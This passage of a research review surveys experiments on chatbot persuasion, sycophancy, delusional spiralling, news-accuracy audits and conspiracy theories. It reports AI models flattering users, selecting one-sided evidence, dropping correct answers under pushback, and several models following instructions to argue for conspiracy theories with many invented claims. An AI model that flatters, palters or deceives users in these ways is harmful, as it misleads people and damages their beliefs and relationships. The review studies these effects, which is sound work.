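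Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect on attitudes when chatbots discussed policy issues without instructions to take a side. Their confidence interval ruled out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. When they told the chatbots to argue for one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with the conversations without that instruction.

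The experiments may disagree because Potter and colleagues used older models and measured support for candidates, while Aldahoul and colleagues measured views on policies. The slant also may not have caused the shift in the earlier study. Among Trump supporters, Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly but had the smallest effect, and some participants reacted against what they saw as bias. For policy opinions, the later study is the better evidence, and it suggests that a default chatbot's slant has little effect in one conversation.

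That result is compatible with *DeliberationBench*, where default chatbots changed opinions on policy, because a chatbot can move people by informing them without drawing them towards its own measured position. But slant could also have produced some of the agreement with the deliberative polls. If deliberation made people more favourable to climate policies, a chatbot that leaned left would move them the same way whether or not it helped them think. The agreement also held for questions about the design of chatbots, where party politics matters less, so slant probably doesn't explain all of it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing proposals where deliberation moved people away from the position the chatbots favour.

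## What does a chatbot that agrees with its users do to their beliefs?

A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, while a politically slanted one pushes all users the same way. Sycophancy can therefore move supporters and opponents of a policy further apart without changing average support, so researchers have to look at each side separately or measure how extreme and how certain people are.

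### Where sycophancy comes from

Training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy even if nobody asks for flattery. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreeable answers slightly higher. Because training keeps pushing towards higher scores, the chatbot can end up agreeing with users consistently, even though raters preferred agreement only slightly.

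Raters do seem to prefer sycophantic replies. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, as Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. But raters' approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may also treat a user's stated guess as a request to help confirm it, or favour text that fits what the user has already written. Researchers have not yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

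### How researchers score it

One method compares how often chatbots and people endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the advice requests, the models' average endorsement rate was 48% above the human rate. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the statements about harmful acts.

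The headline figure of 49% more than humans is probably a difference in percentage points. It is close to the average of these three results, and a ratio can't be calculated for the forum posts because the human rate was zero. If so, models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, compared with 39% for people.

For the advice requests and harmful acts, the rate counts only replies that explicitly endorse or reject the action, and most replies did neither. The typical model took a clear position on 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful acts. A rate of 47% therefore means that it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues took the human baseline from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, whose advice may be blunter than a friend's.

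A pressure test needs no human baseline. Researchers ask a model a question with a known answer, object to its reply and see whether it changes its answer. One such test, SycEval, found sycophancy in 58% of cases, according to Tech Policy Press, but the models tested are now old. That figure includes cases where the objection was right and the model corrected itself. According to Batista and Griffiths, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

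Many conversations have no correct answer to test against, so Rehani and colleagues developed a questionnaire in which people read a conversation and rate eight statements about the chatbot's behaviour. They tested 30 statements on three samples totalling 877 people and kept the eight whose ratings were statistically related. These fall into three groups, which they call uncritical agreement (it supported the user's viewpoint), obsequiousness (it showed excessive flattery) and excitement (it was enthusiastic about the conversation). Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge the user.

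Readers tended to like excitement and dislike obsequiousness, so a chatbot's maker could remove the annoying flattery and leave the uncritical agreement. The scale also doesn't measure whether the agreement was deserved, so a chatbot that supports a user who is right will score higher on uncritical agreement than one that argues with her.

### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how endorsement affects personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The Decoder describes an example in which the sycophantic chatbot validates a user's decision not to invite her sister, while the other chatbot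 brings up the sister's point of view.

| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The figures are differences between the sycophantic and critical groups on scales from 1 to 7. Neither the style of the reply nor its label detectably changed these effects. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical group. This difference may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

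The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew far more about their own quarrel than about an invented one. The result is also harder to call a mistake in real conflicts, since nobody knew who had been in the wrong.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Some of the difference may therefore have come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. In a later experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group did. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone is not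 quite the same as feeling in the right. But it suggests that sycophancy appears to have a larger effect when it is compared with a critical chatbot than with a neutral one.

### Political views

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* included a neutral comparison. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a default chatbot, some with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, and some with one instructed to question it. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

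The sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, according to Tech Policy Press. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also lowered certainty. These changes are small, but they followed brief conversations about issues that many Americans have had years to form opinions on. The default chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

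In a third experiment, with 1,183 people, some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when both supplied facts. Validation alone made the conversation more enjoyable but had no detectable effect on extremity. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which would make a one-sided selection of facts hard for them to notice.

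### Why agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It's tempting to blame these effects on vanity or wishful thinking. Batista and Griffiths show that they can arise without either. Their account uses Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true

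In an invented version of the number game, the true rule is "all even numbers". A user suspects the narrower rule "even numbers that go up by two", but gives it odds of only 1 to 8, a probability of about 0.11. She tells the chatbot her guess, and it replies with 8-10-12. She thinks it picks examples at random from the triples that fit the true rule. Far fewer triples fit the narrow rule, so each of them is more likely to appear if that rule is true. If each is eight times more likely, her odds rise to 1 to 1. When the chatbot then offers 20-22-24, they rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

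The user did the arithmetic correctly, but she was wrong about where the examples came from. The chatbot picked them to fit her guess, so she would have seen such examples whichever rule was true, and her odds should have stayed at 1 to 8.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that if users voice each guess in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot always supplies examples that fit the guess, the average belief doesn't change. Suppose 72 users all start with odds of 1 to 8 on the narrow rule. Eight of them voice that rule, see an example that fits it and move to a probability of one-half. The other 64 voice the broad rule and get random even numbers. By chance, eight of these numbers also fit the narrow rule, so those users move to one-half too, while the other 56 users see examples that rule it out and drop to zero. The average is 16 × ½ ÷ 72, which is still one in nine.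 If the chatbot had ignored the guesses and drawn examples from the true rule, only nine users would have reached one-half, and the average would have fallen to one in sixteen, which is closer to the truth. Sycophantic sampling makes some users surer of a mistake without improving the group's average belief.

The experiment with 557 people tested this account by giving the chatbot different instructions for choosing its examples.

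| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples lost the most confidence but found the rule most often, so the loss was useful. A fifth chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct but none about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Warm praise therefore doesn't seem to be what stopped people from finding it.

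The game is a good way to show this effect because the user gets all their evidence from the chatbot and has no reason to suspect that it was selected in a biased way. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines or taxes can check other sources.

### Delusional spiralling

Some people have become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, had documented almost 300 cases when the paper was written. These reports can't show how often a chatbot causes a delusion, since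 some of the people might have developed one anyway.

Chandra and colleagues therefore built a simulation to test whether sycophancy could produce such spirals. A simulated user starts undecided about, say, whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and is more likely to voice the one she believes more. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and can make it up. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial. The researchers counted a catastrophic spiral whenever she became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which takes 12 more reports for the false side than for the true one.

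Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They happened about half the time with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round, because the user ended up convinced of whichever side she happened to voice first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one round in ten produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, and the reason can be worked out from the paper's settings. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false side, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of two pieces does. When a user voices the false belief, an always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot can therefore support it 64% of the time. When she voices the true belief, the chatbot reports evidence for the false side only if both pieces support it, which happens 16% of the time.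 Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, she voices it so often that most of the accurate evidence she hears supports it, and each round tends to push her further from the truth.

Warning the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. These users tried to estimate how often it was sycophantic, and they spiralled much less. They still spiralled more than users of an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates they noticed the pattern and stopped learning from the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled these users more than one that could lie, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

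Real people may be safer than the ideal reasoner in the simulation, although Chandra and colleagues suggest they can't be. The simulated user hears from nobody else, can't end the conversation and gives every piece of evidence its full weight. A stubborn person who barely updates her beliefs would never reach 99% confidence in a false claim, and a sceptical relative might talk someone else out of it. The researchers also take 50% to 70% as a rough sycophancy rate for real models, based on SycEval, which counts justified corrections as sycophancy along with unjustified ones. The simulation shows that truthful, well-meant agreement can be enough to start a spiral, but not how many people are at risk.

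### Advice that pulled people back

These models of sycophancy imply that people who consult a default chatbot should end up further apart, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They took 30 decisions from earlier economics research, including how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest money, how to estimate a tax bill and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of these decisions. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

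The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument favoured the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. Yet compared with similar people who had decided alone, people who leaned towards a high answer gave answers 0.11 standard deviations lower after the conversation, and those who leaned towards a low answer gave answers 0.10 standard deviations higher. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. Only the decision about how much to pay for two bags of coffee showed even marginal evidence of a wider gap.

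On questions with a correct answer, the conversation also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. As in the number game, people became more confident that they had made the best decision, but here some of the extra confidence was justified. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's views further apart.

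A second version of the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. With this more sycophantic version, however, the narrowing fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

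### What could reconcile the findings

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with users against one that disapproved, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot against not using one. Talking to a mildly sycophantic chatbot could easily be better than deciding alone but worse than talking to a critical one.

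The effect also depends on how sycophantic the chatbot is. In the 30 decisions, raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% removed nearly all of the narrowing. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that the chatbot would start to push people apart at about 80%, but nobody tested that range. Such a reversal would fit the political experiments, where a chatbot told to affirm people's views made them more extreme and a default one did not.

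Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people learn to discount flattery. For example, if a user has learned that a chatbot gives about three more supporting arguments than a case deserves, she counts eight arguments as five. She is misled only if the chatbot adds more than she expects. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. But regular users differ from other people in many ways, and the other experiments fit the idea less well. Participants in the political experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, and players of the number game became more confident because of examples they should have discounted.

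A better explanation is that the effect depends on what information the chatbot adds. In the 30 decisions, it could explain a tax schedule or mention a risk the user had overlooked. The gap narrowed more when it stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The balance of arguments predicted the outcome better than the amount of flattery did. This agrees with the political experiments, where one-sided facts made people more extreme and validation alone did not. In the number game, the chatbot added only the examples it selected. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it has little independent information to correct the user with.

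If this is right, default chatbots will do the most good on questions where they have much more information than the user, and sycophancy will do the most harm where most of their information comes from the user. This prediction is still untested. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but none of their tasks concerned the user's own relationships. An experiment could settle the question by giving people in a real conflict a default chatbot, a neutral one or none.

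### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these results were measured after a single conversation. The main study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day, such as a relationship or a career decision. The chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations.

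People with the sycophantic chatbot still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but less strongly than the neutral group did. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seemed less satisfying because the chatbot offered nearly as much understanding with less effort. Their statistical analysis supports this, but they did not randomize how understood people felt, so something else may explain the link between that feeling and satisfaction.

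The effects on beliefs were weaker. People in the sycophantic group felt more certain of their perspectives than people whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than the neutral group. The sycophantic group also showed no loss of intellectual humility and did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person, although sycophantic chatbots had inflated such ratings in the political experiments. Three weeks of personal advice therefore produced no sign of the growing overconfidence that the Bayesian models predict for someone who hears only agreement. However, participants chose from 16 topics and moved between them, so few would have pursued one suspicion for days, as people in the reported spirals did.

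### Warning labels

Lawmakers in California and New York have considered regulating AI companions partly through warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label protects users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that treated their actions as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also stated that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

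The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label detectably reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible. For the strongest label, the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right.

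Being forewarned helped Chandra and colleagues' simulated users more than a general warning helps real people, because the simulated users kept track of how often the chatbot agreed with them and adjusted how they interpreted every later reply. People who read a general warning don't have that running estimate and can't tell which compliments to discount.

Warnings about political bias did weaken persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, but there the chatbot was arguing against what people believed, so distrusting it gave them a reason to keep their own view. When a chatbot agrees with someone, distrusting it doesn't give them an argument for the other side. The two studies also differed in topic and outcome, so this explanation would need a direct test, such as one that adds the other person's likely account of the quarrel to the warning.

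## Do chatbots leave people better or worse informed?

Audits measure errors in chatbots' answers, while experiments measure errors in what users come to believe, so neither can replace the other. Suppose Dana thinks fares cover 60% of her bus company's costs, when the true figure is 20%. If a chatbot tells her 25%, an auditor would mark the answer wrong, but her belief would go from 40 points off to 5. Another chatbot might give her a false impression of how free bus schemes usually turn out by telling her only about two towns where they failed. If everything it said about those towns was true, an auditor who checked each statement would find no error.

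### How accurate the answers are

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 of these broadcasters, including the BBC, reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details.

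The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, so it is not the share of false answers. A missing attribution makes an answer harder to check, but the reader may still get the right facts. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. The audit is more than a year old, and it found some improvement on an earlier BBC study.

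Newer audits mostly cover narrower sets of questions. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, tested seven AI tools on practical questions about voting. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

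The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In the 22 questions analysed in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on sensitive topics such as asylum support. More typically, they gave an old figure as the current one or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. Full Fact (2026) also found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false stories that had recently gone viral, both before and after its staff had written about them.

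### How the choice of questions drives the rate

Chatbots are good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, every model rejected all eleven myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. Chatbots do worse on falsehoods that fact-checkers haven't addressed. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes a study in which Morgan Wack and other researchers tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected these narratives 93% of the time if a certified fact-checker had addressed them, and 76% if none had.

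Chatbots' error rates also depend on the wording and language of the question. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that models made more errors when the user added a wrong guess to the question, such as that the capital of France is London. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, includes in its audits some prompts that imitate someone trying to produce false claims. These prompts are a fair test of a chatbot's safeguards, but they overstate how often ordinary users will encounter errors. In NewsGuard's audit of pro-China falsehoods, chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

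Repeating a question can also make it harder for a chatbot to answer correctly. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "All spiders are venomous to humans", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the models affirmed the falsehoods in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, with 4 responses out of 5,000. GPT-3.5 had the highest, affirming 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%.

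Even in this test, the rate depended on which statements the researchers chose and how they scored the replies. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. A reply that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood also counted as an affirmation. In a second experiment, with 33 increasingly forceful prompts, DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest model to persuade. Kelley, writing for the University of Arizona, attributes this mostly to its sarcastic replies, which the researchers could not reliably interpret.

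All seven models are now old, and few people repeat one sentence 50 times. Newer tests apply more natural pressure, and models still give in. In a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026, researchers objected to climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, usually at the first objection, according to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026). The report gives no results for individual models in this experiment, so people can't use it to learn how their own chatbot behaves. *FIGS* (2026) compares recent models. Failing to resist pressure was the most common sycophantic fault in every one of them, and the number of test samples with this fault ranged from 54 of 390 for Grok 4.6 to 178 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Adding a prompt that asked for factual answers made every model less sycophantic.

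An error rate for chatbots means little without a description of the questions asked. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 2% of questions about settled facts and 30% of questions about yesterday's news. An audit with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 16%. Someone who asks about yesterday's news once in every twenty questions, and about settled facts otherwise, would get wrong answers 3.4% of the time, while someone who asks only about yesterday's news would get them 30% of the time.

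### Chatbots against search engines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested what people learn from chatbots in randomized trials with 2,858 people. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, in which 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much the ratings would have changed without research.

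People became better informed whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. They believed true statements more and false statements less on the topics they had researched. In the study's statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 units. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this effect by 0.02 units, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users were also slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for search engine users.

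The title's claim that chatbots work as well as search is a little too strong, because the interval is wider than the range of differences that Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat as negligible. People could gain anywhere from about a third less to half more from a chatbot than from a search engine. But the trial is good evidence that researching these topics with a chatbot doesn't leave people with more false beliefs than they started with.

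In a second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its default prompt or with an instruction to be either persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned on average. The trial's design could explain why this seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so it would have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it. The sycophantic one supported whatever each person already believed. Effects in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

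The chatbots in these trials also relied less on the web than today's do, which typically search it before answering. Search engines have also changed, and many now put an AI summary above the links. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* therefore warns that the results may not hold for later models.

Unlike the UK trials, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* included a group of people who got no help. In two nationally representative experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety, Americans used ChatGPT, Google or nothing. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in either respect. They did understand the material they had researched better than Google users did. Most of the benefit seems to come from looking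 something up, whichever tool people use. If so, a chatbot will help most when someone would otherwise not have searched.

*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* is less favourable to chatbots. It begins with an audit of 592,008 articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for 80,640 political queries in 11 countries. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more controversial than Google News's, though an earlier version of the paper, *The News with ChatGPT*, notes that they were also slightly less partisan. The researchers then randomly assigned 922 people in the United States and India to one of four ways of retrieving news. GPT-4o users reported learning more but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate information, especially if they used it as a chatbot. Participants who were not men gained more knowledge than men but lost more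 accuracy.

The results may differ from those of the UK trials partly because the chatbot was compared with Google News rather than an ordinary web search. Google News is a stronger alternative because it leads people to articles from news outlets, while a web search can lead anywhere. The UK trials also measured a different outcome. They tested beliefs about the topics people had just researched, and someone can learn about one topic without getting better at judging claims in general. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites a study by Rani, Danry and colleagues in which conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognizing it. The gap between reported learning and accuracy also suggests that surveys asking users whether a chatbot informed them can mislead. People who hear mostly agreement can likewise become more confident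 without becoming more accurate.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

In the search experiments, chatbots answered questions, but other researchers have instructed them to correct a particular false belief. They often choose conspiracy theories, because people who believe them have a reputation for ignoring corrections. *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, by Bonnefon and Bago, describes a 2024 experiment with more than 2,000 believers. A brief conversation in which a chatbot argued against each participant's theory reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

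The content of a chatbot's arguments seems to matter more than who people think is making them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether people defer to a machine because it seems neutral. The study involved 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or some other unfounded belief. The researchers randomly introduced the chatbot as an AI tool or as a human expert, and varied whether it used a human-like tone. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, with no significant differences between the versions. Experiments that vary the chatbot's instructions, such as *Just the Facts* (2026), support the same conclusion. According to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), such experiments have identified relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient.

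Talking with a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory even soon after an event, when few facts are known. Costello and colleagues ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 Americans in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all suspected a conspiracy. Discussing their theories with the chatbot reduced their belief in them by about 7 points out of 100 compared with chatting about something unrelated, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more often advised people to wait for information and consult credible sources. It did not detectably increase trust in the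 official explanation of that attempt, perhaps because there was no clear one yet.

It is unclear whether these conversations make people less suspicious of later events. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, people who had talked with the chatbot were no less likely than others to see a conspiracy behind a church shooting in Michigan. Their general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but that result was only just statistically significant.

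Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against it. In a fact check, 91% of the theories were rated false and 2% true. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so the safeguards apparently offered no protection.

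Every group in the experiments had a persuasive conversation. Random assignment therefore establishes a gap of about 25 points between the two sides, but not exactly how much each side contributed to it. Control groups in similar earlier studies barely changed, so both effects are probably real.

Although the average effects were similar, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The misleading chatbot made many people somewhat more suspicious, while the debunking one led a smaller number to abandon the theory almost entirely. People's impressions of the chatbot gave them little protection against being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and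 more informative than the debunking chatbot's, and no more biased.

### Corrections and an instruction to be accurate

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

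This correction was close to ideal because it came immediately, addressed the particular claims each person had just read, and included an admission of deception. A fact-checker usually doesn't know what a chatbot has told someone in private. In another study, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, debunking reduced the influence of a misleading AI-generated article, but eliminated it only when people had also been warned about AI-generated information beforehand.

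It would be better to stop the chatbot from misleading people in the first place. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. In the fourth, they let newer models invent evidence, restrained only by the models' own safeguards.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
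|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The accuracy instruction removed well over half of the misleading effect and left the debunking effect about as strong as before. The misleading effect shrank partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and users' belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, belief rose by roughly 8 points, which was 64% of the standard version's effect.

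A chatbot can mislead people considerably by making claims that are mostly true but selective, a practice known as paltering. To prevent this, an instruction to be accurate would have to cover the impression an answer leaves as well as its individual statements.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued for the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to, and argued against it in most of the rest. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations. Belief fell by 14.0 points as a result of GPT-5.2's responses, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

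People were more cautious about what they would share. In the last experiment, they wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share them. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation with Claude, Gemini or Grok under instructions to mislead, it rose by less than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same instructions, and the share fell by 20.8 points. Nobody published anything, but the result suggests a chatbot's corrections may spread further from person to person than its falsehoods.

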